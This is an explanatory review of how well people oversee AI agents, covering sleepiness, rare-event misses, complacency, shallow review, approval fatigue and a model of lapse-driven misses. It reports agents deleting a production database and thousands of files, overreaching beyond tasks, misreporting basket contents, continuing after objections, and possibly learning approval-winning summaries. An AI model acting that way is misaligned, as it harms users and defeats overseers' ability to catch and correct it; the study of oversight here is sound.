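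Schreier, Roth and Mathis (2015), in *Subjective perception of sleepiness in a driving simulator*, tested 24 people after a night without sleep, both with nothing to do and in a driving simulator. Seven fell asleep without signalling that they felt sleepy when they had nothing to do, but all 24 signalled before falling asleep in the simulator. Schreier and colleagues suggest that driving helps people notice their sleepiness because drivers constantly see how well they are doing. They add that nobody knows how well people detect their own sleepiness in jobs with little or no such feedback.

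Between approval requests, Ines gets no feedback on how well she is watching, so her ability to notice her own lapses is probably somewhere between that of people in the simulator and people in the empty room.

### Sleepiness while supervising a self-driving car

Supervising a self-driving car is closer to Ines's job, because the person watches a machine that usually needs no help. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021) ran three simulator studies with 59 people in total, who slept about six hours a night. Each person spent about 48 minutes driving and 48 minutes supervising while the car drove itself, in random order. In the third study, they could listen to music they had chosen.

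During both drives the researchers counted slow, rolling eye movements, which are typical of people who are falling asleep. Afterwards, participants rated their sleepiness and took a five-minute PVT. The averages were:

| Study | Task | Sleepiness rating (1 to 9) | Slow eye movements | PVT lapses afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Driving | 5.4 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| First | Supervising | 6.9 | 14.5 | 2.3 |
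| Second | Driving | 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Second | Supervising | 6.6 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| Third, with music | Driving | 4.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Third, with music | Supervising | 5.9 | 5.8 | 0.5 |

Supervising made people sleepier, and on average they could tell. That is encouraging for oversight, because they had no more feedback on their watching than Ines does. But they gave their ratings after the drive, when a researcher asked, so we don't know whether they would have spoken up during the drive, before their eyes began to roll. In the music study, people felt sleepier after supervising than after driving but had no more PVT lapses, so a higher sleepiness rating doesn't always mean worse performance.

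The same people, after the same amount of sleep, rated their sleepiness differently depending on what they had just been doing. If Ines's employer asks her at one o'clock, before she sits down, how sleepy she is, her answer may be a poor guide to how she will feel after 45 minutes of watching. Asking during the watch would be better.

### Asking about individual microsleeps

A sleepiness rating doesn't show whether someone noticed a particular three-second microsleep. Researchers could test this by having people monitor something for an hour, interrupting them just after some of their microsleeps, and asking whether they had just been asleep. The researchers would also have to interrupt people while they were awake, to find out how often they say yes anyway. No published study of a monitoring task appears to have done this.

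The nearest evidence comes from an overnight sleep study. In *Multimodal assessment of sleep-wake perception in insomnia disorder*, Schneider, Fehér and colleagues (2025) used a vibrating wristband to wake 30 healthy adults and 30 people with insomnia up to 12 times each. Each time, they asked, "Just now, were you awake or asleep?" They analysed only awakenings that followed at least two minutes of non-REM (non-rapid-eye-movement) sleep. The healthy adults answered "awake" in 145 of 299 cases (49 percent), and they were highly certain of their answers, whether they said awake or asleep.

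If people can sleep for two minutes and confidently say that they were awake, they could easily overlook a three-second microsleep. But 49 percent isn't a reliable estimate of the share of microsleeps that an overseer would miss. The researchers left out another 103 attempts to wake the healthy adults because the sleepers didn't respond to the wristband. Those people may have been more deeply asleep and more likely to know it, so leaving them out could have made the figure too high. People in bed also lack some of the clues that a person at a desk has. In the steering study, microsleeps often ended with a noticeable jerk of the head.

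Other clues, such as the eyes closing, may come only after a lapse has begun. Peiris and colleagues observed that the arrow usually stopped moving slightly before the man's eyes closed. If lapses at a desk follow the same order, Ines would stop taking in the log before her eyes closed.

People may also not know whether they have lapsed. *Optimising the caffeine nap for counteracting driver sleepiness* reports that when patients with sleep apnoea were asked whether they had fallen asleep, about half said yes and 32 percent were unsure. With a yes-or-no question, like the one in the steering study, the unsure patients would have had to give a definite answer.

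### What an employer could use self-reports for

Self-reports are probably most useful for ending a watch early. Watling and colleagues (2016) asked 26 moderately sleep-deprived people to watch for hazards in a simulated driving task and to stop when they felt too sleepy to drive. All of them stopped, after 40 minutes on average, though one stopped after 12.5 minutes and another after 73. The researchers judged that nobody had had a microsleep before stopping. When offered a 30-minute nap afterwards, 23 of the 26 fell asleep, so most had been right about being sleepy.

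They may still have stopped later than they should have. *Too sleepy to drive*, which appears to be an earlier report of the same experiment, says brain recordings suggested that several participants were very sleepy before they stopped. It concludes that people perceived their sleepiness inaccurately and didn't act on it well.

Asking people how sleepy they are won't help unless someone acts on the answer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Can People Tell When They're Too Sleepy to Drive Safely?* describes an experiment in which people drove a simulator after no more than five hours' sleep. One group pressed a button if they felt likely to crash. Two other groups did the same, but were also prompted every 200 seconds to rate how likely they were to fall asleep. One of these two groups also rated how likely they were to crash. The prompts did not significantly change how dangerously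 people drove. Ines's employer would need someone ready to take over when she gives a high rating.

That person would often take over unnecessarily. In Anderson and colleagues' study, the cut-offs that caught every near-crash would also have given a warning before 23 to 36 percent of the quarter-hours without one. Near-crashes occurred in about 5 percent of quarter-hours, so in 100 quarter-hours an employer would respond to about five real dangers and 22 to 34 false alarms. The researchers also chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, so they would probably do somewhat worse with new drivers. That many false alarms may be acceptable if relief means swapping seats with a colleague, but not if it means stopping the agent for the day.

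Self-reports could also help Ines make up for some of the lapses she notices. If she catches herself drifting, she can immediately reread the last minute or two of the log. She should probably go back further than feels necessary, because people are often slow to notice that their attention has drifted. But her employer shouldn't assume she watched the rest of the log properly just because she didn't report a lapse.

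An employer shouldn't use self-reports to count lapses or rank overseers. Someone who has few lapses and notices most of them could report the same number as someone who has many and notices few. Rankings would also give people a reason to report fewer lapses. The students in these experiments risked at most a five-dollar bonus by admitting that their minds had wandered, but an overseer might fear losing their job.

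## How overseers miss events while paying attention

Even if Ines stayed fully alert from one o'clock to five, she could miss both the upload and the swapped dates. She might read the web address and decide it was harmless, or carefully check twenty records that all happened to have the right dates. More rest wouldn't prevent these mistakes, and a camera pointed at her eyes wouldn't detect them.

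AI agents' errors are often hard to spot, even for someone paying attention, because they can look like correct work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents by what went wrong between agents and their users, including 152 in which the user didn't catch an error. In 114 of these, the error was in finished work that looked correct. In the other 38, the agent carried the error into later steps without exposing it. These counts don't show how common such failures are or how attentive the users were.

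### Rare events

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, in a simplified version of airport baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. This effect is separate from the vigilance decrement because it depends on how rare the targets are, not on how long someone has been watching.

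According to later work by Wolfe's group, people who seldom find a target miss more of them because they demand more evidence before reporting one and give up each search sooner. Some misses may also be keypress errors. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer and the effect mostly disappeared, which suggests that people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it too soon. But in 2009, Wolfe's group found that people still often missed some kinds of rare target when they could correct themselves.

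If Ines's last thirty audits found nothing wrong, she may stop comparing records after the first few match.

Wanting more evidence for a rare event isn't necessarily a mistake. Write p for the share of log lines that are dangerous. Write L for how many times more likely a line is to look the way it does if it is dangerous than if it is harmless. To keep her expected losses as low as possible, Ines should stop the agent when

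L > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless stop / cost of a miss).

If half the lines were dangerous and both mistakes were equally bad, she should stop whenever L is above 1. If only one line in 10,000 is dangerous, L must be above 9,999, so she should let almost every odd address pass. But a needless stop takes a few minutes, while a miss could expose 900 passport numbers. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 1 again.

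It is hard to make people less reluctant to report rare targets. Wolfe's group tried several methods in experiments from 2007, and most failed. Short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback did work, which is one argument for planted test events.

Rarity may also make people worse at telling targets from everything else. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) had 56 people watch a stream of images and respond to the occasional ones that lasted 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. The longer images made up 10, 15 or 20 percent of the stream, and people distinguished them better when they were more common. Dangerous lines make up far less than 10 percent of Ines's log, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be for her.

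### Automation that usually works

People also check a machine less once it has worked well for a while, which researchers call complacency. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system detected a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

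When participants only had to monitor for malfunctions, they did well regardless of how reliable the automation was. This suggests that people with several tasks shift their attention to the ones that seem to need it, which is reasonable but sometimes a mistake. By this account, Ines would be most at risk of complacency if her employer also expected her to answer email.

Regular users of generative AI describe something similar. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 of them about times they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some had consciously decided that a task wasn't worth checking. Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't checked carefully, for example when they found that a chatbot had cited an article that didn't exist.

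Trust can also narrow what an attentive person looks at. In the experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people each did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others, all on websites with manipulative features, such as an already ticked box that shares the customer's data. When overseeing, several people looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen and never saw the alternatives. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66 percent of cases when overseeing the agent and 59 percent when working alone.

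They nevertheless avoided the manipulation more often with the agent than alone for ten of the 16 features, equally often for four and less often for two. For the ticked box, avoidance rose from 33 to 80 percent. People often stopped the agent because it had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided tricks they hadn't noticed. Only about 11 people faced each feature in each condition, so the percentages for individual features are rough. Participants also watched recordings of the agent, which they could pause, and had none of their own money or data at stake.

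### Shallow review of finished work

The most detailed evidence on shallow review comes from Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with 36 programmers. Each programmer had a coding agent write six short functions and then handed them off as finished. Two of the functions were correct. Two had errors that made automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. The other two each had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the checks but broke a written requirement. The researchers had told all the programmers that the checks covered only basic functionality.

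The programmers fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result, or 39 percent. In one task, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from the customer's total. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

The researchers traced what the programmers did in each task, which shows where the 43 failures occurred:

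| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In most failures, the programmers did more than the minimum. General checks included rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to review its own code. Lapses are a poor explanation for most of these failures, because the code stayed on the screen for minutes and a programmer who lapsed could resume reading afterwards. A lapse might have contributed to some of the misread evidence, but the experiment didn't measure momentary lapses.

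The programmers were usually confident even when they failed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a more useful warning sign. Sixteen programmers fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point higher for the one they fixed. But programmers who generally rated themselves highly weren't reliably more thorough than their colleagues. Ines's employer would therefore learn more by asking whether she had checked a batch more carefully than usual than by asking how sure she was.

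Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of this gap must be time spent fixing the code after finding the defect. Making overseers spend ten minutes on every review might therefore achieve little, especially if they spent the extra time rerunning the same example.

Programming skill seems to have mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. Success rates for individual defects ranged from 8 to 75 percent, so the overall rate of 39 percent depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

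Programmers seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came right after one with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If the effect is real, a warning at two o'clock might make Ines check the next batch closely but not the one after that.

The second figure comes from only six people, and one more success would have doubled it. The two groups also faced partly different tasks, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Across all the orders, programmers did about equally well before and after a visible failure (39 and 40 percent). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

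Programmers improved more clearly between the two halves of the experiment, fixing 28 percent of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51 percent in the last three. They made extra checks equally often in both halves, but in the second half they were better at recognising a defect from the results. Between the halves, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed, and one programmer said this made them suspect a trap. Although practice may also have helped, feedback may make review less shallow, and Ines rarely gets it.

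The experiment is limited evidence of how people oversee agents for an afternoon. The tasks took minutes, and one programmer said they checked less because the tasks felt low-stakes. An overseer working with real guests' records might take more care, but would also have far more to check.

Other studies have found similar shortcuts. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, an assumption that can lead people to miss defects the tests don't catch. In one small experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a technology company judged answers that a web-browsing agent had already produced. They recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often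 explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The questions differed between the displays, so the displays may not account for the whole gap.

A better display may not solve the problem. In a test with 12 people, a new display based on these lessons helped them find errors faster but barely changed their overall accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

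### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. The post reported that users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 93 percent of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 percent in August 2026.

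A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are inattentive, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful reviewer who refuses nine of the dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones that look suspicious has the same 97.1 percent approval rate as a careless reviewer who refuses one dangerous request and 28 harmless ones.

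Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, which shows that they don't approve everything automatically. But this doesn't show that they neglect the smaller requests, because a plan involves many choices a user might want to change, while a request to list the files in a folder rarely gives anyone a reason to refuse.

Attentive people may also approve a dangerous action because they can't tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and links 105 of them to problems with user review. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, so nobody was reviewing individual actions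 at all. (Some reports involved both problems.)

People also report lapses from fatigue and habit. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. An employer who sees the approval rate rise therefore can't assume that the overseer has good reason to trust the agent more.

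The best way to tell careful from careless approval is to include a request that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

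Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

A request waits for an answer, so lapses in attention can hardly explain why 86 percent of testers approved. However, the testers worked in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own work might do considerably better than 13.6 percent. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the comparison to explain why it was making automated review the default.

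People did much better in a simulated day of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant as it dealt with email and a trip. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions.

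The figure may be higher because Yan's requests described each action in plain language, the study took about 11 minutes, and unwanted actions were common. Not every approval was a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which went beyond the task but would be welcome to many travellers. Without that action, the group blocked 68 percent.

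Reducing the number of requests didn't help in Yan's study. In a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten. This group blocked 54 percent of the unwanted actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40 percent of the unwanted actions.

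Most people in the third group chose "ask" for most of their rules and then said yes when asked. They approved 67 percent of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group that reviewed each action individually. The difference may partly reflect who was asked, since people who had chosen "never" saw no request. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment had ended. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that people approve bad actions mainly because they get too many requests, at least in a session this short.

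### Watching an agent while it works

Few experiments have had people oversee an agent live. In the first experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people each ran three tasks at once with a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and guessed it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

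The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents paid a different price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent's interface prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right time. The rest may have been busy with the other two tasks, so these misses don't show that anyone's attention lapsed.

Another participant was ordering a pizza with side dishes. They read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the basket and believed it, but the basket contained only two. Reading the log more carefully, however long they spent on it, would not have revealed the error. Ines has the same problem if her agent reports that it has copied a batch correctly when it hasn't.

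Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of overseeing agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but participants' success at intervening once a problematic action was visible did not improve as much. Participants' comments suggested that they intervened when they could recognise that their judgment was needed. By the same logic, Ines could have protected the passport numbers more reliably by restricting the agent's web access at one o'clock than by watching for uploads all afternoon.

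Overseers may also notice a problem too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* includes 60 incidents in which users saw that something was wrong but didn't have time to prevent the immediate harm. In 54 of them, users regained control only after the agent had begun or finished a consequential action. In another 25 incidents, the agent continued or escalated its mistaken actions after the user objected. Someone who counted only the harm would record these as failures of oversight, although the overseer had noticed the problem.

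The studies that report how often people caught problems gave very different results:

| Study | What people oversaw | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* | A guessed price during a live run | Noticed the guess | 3 of 6 |
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* | Wrong answers from finished runs | Judged the answer correctly | 39–65% |
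| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code with a silent defect | Fixed the defect | 39% |
| Yan | Simulated actions beyond the task, each needing approval | Refused the action | 60% |
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among many requests | Refused the command | 14% |

These figures suggest that alert overseers can miss a large share of errors, but an average would mean little because the problems differed so much in how obvious and how common they were. In nearly all these cases, the evidence stayed available until the person acted, so brief lapses probably caused few of the misses. None of the experiments tested a transient event like Ines's upload.

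### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. The basic idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. Mitchell and her co-authors think agents make this worse because overseers have to judge long sequences of actions that they didn't plan and can barely keep up with.

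One argument is that overseers get worse at catching errors both within a session and over months. Within a session, they tire of approving requests and start to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. Over months, they do less of the underlying work themselves and become worse at recognising when it is wrong. This could also create a feedback loop if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, because the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval from tired people.

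The evidence is strongest for the first change, a decline within a session, but it isn't conclusive. Anthropic's figures fit such a decline, but the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues got better as they went along, after seeing their results. For the loss of skill over months, Mitchell and her co-authors cite research on extended use of AI and developers' own accounts. One of the studies they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with help is quite different from checking an agent's work, and weaker connectivity during the task doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. Mitchell and her co-authors present the feedback loop as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it.

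Mitchell and her co-authors respond to the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to settle into good habits. The programmers' improvement suggests that people can adapt when they get prompt feedback. But the programmers' confidence didn't match their results any better afterwards, so they may not know when they have adapted enough.

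Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and her co-authors partly agree, but reply that a tired person may not read an explanation closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no display can make up for a session that is too long. In the small experiment, the improved display made people faster but not noticeably more accurate, which supports their reply.

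The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making agents do what people want. One reply is that nobody has yet demonstrated this, and that agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes. Another is that training on people's preferences could make matters worse if those people prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones. These are good reasons to keep checking agents' work, but they don't show that a person has to do all the checking.

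To check whether overseers lose skill, researchers could test them on comparable sets of errors at the start and end of a year, and do the same with colleagues who still did the work by hand. If only the overseers got worse, even when well rested, that would be much better evidence of lost skill than a falling rejection rate.

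## Estimating how many events an overseer would miss through lapses

A simple model roughly estimates how often lapses would make an overseer miss an event. It uses three numbers: the share of time the overseer spends lapsing (p), the average length of a lapse (m) and the time an event stays visible (d).

Ines misses an event completely if she is already lapsing when it appears and the lapse lasts until it has gone. If events come at random moments, the chance that she is lapsing when one appears is p. She then misses the whole event if the lapse lasts at least another d seconds.

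Suppose lapse lengths follow an exponential distribution, which means that a lapse is equally likely to end in the next second however long it has already lasted. The time left when the event appears then averages m seconds, even though part of the lapse is over. (A random moment is more likely to fall in a long lapse than in a short one, which makes up for the part that has passed.) The chance that the remaining time exceeds d is e^(−d/m), where e is about 2.718. So

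chance of missing the event = p × e^(−d/m).

Every extra m seconds on the screen cuts the chance of a miss by 63 percent.

In the steering study by Peiris and colleagues, the men spent 5 percent of their time lapsing, and the average lapse lasted 3.4 seconds. With those values, the formula gives the chances below. If q is the chance of missing any given event, the chance of missing at least one of 20 events is 1 − (1 − q)^20.

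| Event visible for | Chance of missing it | Chance of missing at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 seconds | 1.8% | 31% |
| 8 seconds | 0.48% | 9% |
| 10 seconds | 0.26% | 5% |
| 60 seconds | About 1 in a billion | Practically nil |

The web address in Ines's log stays on screen for eight seconds. If she lapsed as often as the men in the steering study, she would have about one chance in 210 of missing it through a lapse, but she may lapse more or less often than they did.

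### Transient and persistent events

Doubling the share of time spent in lapses doubles the chance of a miss, but keeping an event on screen for a minute instead of ten seconds makes a miss millions of times less likely. Brief lapses therefore mainly cause people to miss events that appear only briefly. When people miss something that stays in view for minutes or hours, the cause is usually something else, such as shallow review, which led many programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues to hand off defective code.

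A real transient event can be too fast even for an attentive overseer. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The formula gives a 0.35 percent chance that a lapse would hide a nine-second event. But Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion took a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that such a command took effect immediately and that customers couldn't undo it, although Railway later recovered the data.

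The duration d should be the time in which an overseer can still act on the event, which may be shorter than the time the event stays visible. If d is shorter than the time it takes to read a line and react, watching closely makes no difference.

Railway has since given customers 48 hours to undo any deletion, as Abdelwahab describes. An overseer who misses a deletion during a lapse can now still reverse it if they notice it within that time.

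In some events, harm builds up while the overseer isn't looking. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or roughly 480 files a second. A brief lapse would almost never last through the whole deletion, but a 3.4-second delay in responding would allow about 1,600 more files to be deleted. An overseer who lapsed 5 percent of the time would usually be attentive when the deletions began, so lapses would add an average of only about 80 deleted files. Taking five seconds to understand what was happening would add 2,400.

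### How the assumptions affect the estimate

The model assumes that Ines recognises a dangerous line the moment she looks back. If she instead needs three uninterrupted seconds to read and understand the web address, and must start again after a lapse, she will miss the line when one lapse covers the time from three to five seconds after it appears. She then has less than three seconds on either side of the lapse. The lapse has to cover only those two seconds, so the chance of a miss is 5% × e^(−2/3.4), or 2.8 percent, almost six times the original estimate. For an event that lasts a minute, the chance is still negligible.

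People may also need time to recover from a lapse. In *Temporal evolution of neural activity and connectivity during microsleeps*, Poudel, Innes and Jones (2018) compared how accurately 15 people who had spent only four hours in bed followed a moving disc in the second before and the second after a microsleep. They were less accurate just after a microsleep than when they were alert, but more accurate than just before it, and this improvement tended to be larger after longer microsleeps.

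Poudel and colleagues suggest that a microsleep briefly relieves the pressure to sleep. Part of the improvement afterward may just reflect how badly people perform as they nod off. Either way, Ines probably wouldn't be at her best when she looked back at the log, and the ability to understand a line may take longer to recover than the ability to move a joystick.

The average lapse length of 3.4 seconds is probably too low for this purpose because it weights every man equally. Dividing the group's total lapse time by its number of lapses gives about 4.6 seconds, which raises the estimated chance of missing a ten-second event from 0.26 to 0.57 percent.

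Very long lapses also seem to be more common than the model assumes. Peiris and colleagues found that the frequency of lapses fell roughly exponentially with their length up to about nine seconds, then levelled off. In a later experiment that Jones, Poudel and colleagues (2010) describe, eight of 20 rested people fell asleep for more than 15 seconds during a 50-minute tracking task, despite being in a noisy, uncomfortable brain scanner.

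For any distribution of lapse lengths, the chance of missing an event that lasts d seconds is the total time by which lapses longer than d exceed d, divided by the length of the watch. If Ines took one 90-second nap in four hours, she would miss any one-minute event that began in the first 30 seconds of the nap. The chance of that is 30 in 14,400, or 0.2 percent, which is small but about two million times the model's estimate. The risk of missing a one-minute event through a lapse is negligible only if the overseer stays awake.

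### Heavy lapsers

One of the 15 men in the steering study spent 26.3 percent of his time lapsing. Since nobody averaged more than 141.5 lapses per hour, his lapses must have lasted at least 6.7 seconds on average. An overseer like him would miss about 5.9 percent of ten-second events and have a 70 percent chance of missing at least one of 20. He would spend about five times as long lapsing as the average man, but he would miss ten-second events at more than 20 times the rate estimated in the table because his lapses would also be longer.

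Using average figures therefore underestimates the risk even for the group as a whole. If the other 14 men had never lapsed, this one man would still have brought the group's average chance of missing a ten-second event to 0.39 percent, compared with the 0.26 percent in the table. To estimate how many transient events its overseers miss, an employer needs to know how long each person's lapses last, and especially whether anyone has long ones.

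### Changes over the afternoon

The model also assumes that Ines lapses equally often all afternoon. If events are spread evenly and lapses stay the same length, the estimate doesn't depend on this assumption, because the expected number of misses depends only on the average share of time she spends lapsing over the whole watch. In the steering study, the number of lapses rose and fell during the hour, but their length stayed fairly stable. The 5 percent figure is a bigger problem, because it comes from one-hour sessions and the average over four hours could be higher or lower.

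The timing of events matters more if they are not spread evenly. Suppose Ines lapses 2 percent of the time in the first half of her watch and 8 percent in the second. If three-quarters of the dangerous events come in the second half, she will be lapsing at the start of 6.5 percent of them, compared with 5 percent if they were spread evenly. Events could cluster late if agents make more mistakes as a run goes on, for example because they build on earlier errors. But some events may end a lapse sooner than the model assumes, such as when the agent's log suddenly speeds up or fills with red text.

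Lapses also tend to cluster. In the steering study, the arrow stopped less than once per hour while a man looked alert, about 22 times per hour while he looked slightly drowsy, and 67 times per hour while he looked very drowsy.

Suppose all of Ines's lapses come in one drowsy spell that takes up a fifth of her watch, and she is lapsing for a quarter of that spell. She still lapses for 5 percent of the whole watch, so her chance of missing a single event at a random time doesn't change. But if 20 events of 3.4 seconds each come within a few minutes, her chance of missing at least one falls from 31 percent to about 17 percent, because she will probably be alert at the time. If they come during the drowsy spell, she will miss about two of them on average.

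Runs of lapses are a bigger problem when an event takes time to understand. During her drowsy spell, Ines would average only about ten seconds between lapses. If she needed 20 uninterrupted seconds to work out what the agent was doing, only about one gap in seven would be long enough, assuming the gaps also follow an exponential distribution. She could then miss an event that stayed on screen for a minute, even though no single lapse lasted that long.

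### Adding a second overseer

Suppose Tomas watches the same log as Ines, and each spends 5 percent of the time lapsing. If their lapses are unrelated, both will be lapsing 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, of the time. They both miss an event only if both are lapsing when it appears and both lapses outlast it, so the chance is p² × e^(−2d/m). For an event visible for 3.4 seconds, this is about 0.03 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for Ines alone.

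Two people on the same shift are likely to get drowsy at similar times, which makes them more likely to lapse together. If each lapses 2 percent of the time in the first half of the shift and 8 percent in the second, each averages 5 percent. Multiplying those averages suggests that they lapse together 0.25 percent of the time. But if their lapses are independent within each half, they lapse together 0.04 percent of the time in the first half and 0.64 percent in the second, which averages 0.34 percent.

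Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general rule for backup computer programs in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*. Engineers had hoped that if two teams wrote a program separately, the two versions would rarely fail together. However, some inputs are harder than others, so even separately written programs tend to fail on the same ones. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give the rule as

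chance that both fail = (average chance of failure)² + variance.

The variance measures how much the chance of failure varies from one input to another. For Ines and Tomas, it measures how much the share of time they spend lapsed varies between the two halves of the shift. Each half is 3 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.03², or 0.0009. Adding this to 0.05², or 0.0025, gives 0.0034.

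Shared failures can also be rarer than expected by chance. Popov and Littlewood explain that this can happen when teams use different methods and find different inputs difficult. If Tomas lapsed 8 percent of the time in the first half and 2 percent in the second, while Ines did the reverse, they would lapse together only 0.16 percent of the time.

Even if both overseers' attention dips at the same times, adding the second would cut the chance of missing a 3.4-second event from 1.8 percent to about 0.05 percent. A second overseer helps much less with errors that both people find hard to recognise. Suppose half of all errors are hard, and each overseer misses 90 percent of the hard ones and 10 percent of the easy ones. Each overseer then misses 50 percent of all errors, and together they miss 41 percent, compared with 25 percent if their misses were independent.

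Experiments on pairs provide some support for the calculation. In *The Independence and Interdependence of Coacting Observers in Regard to Performance Efficiency*, people watched for collision courses in a simulated drone-control task, and pairs who worked independently detected more signals than people working alone. Bergum and Lehr (1962), in *Vigilance performance as a function of paired monitoring*, had people monitor a circle of lights for 90 minutes and found that pairing did not improve individuals' performance overall. The benefit of a second overseer therefore seems to come from having another chance to catch the event rather than from either person watching better. Ines and Tomas could lose that benefit if each assumed the other was watching.

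### Why the number of undetected misses is unknown

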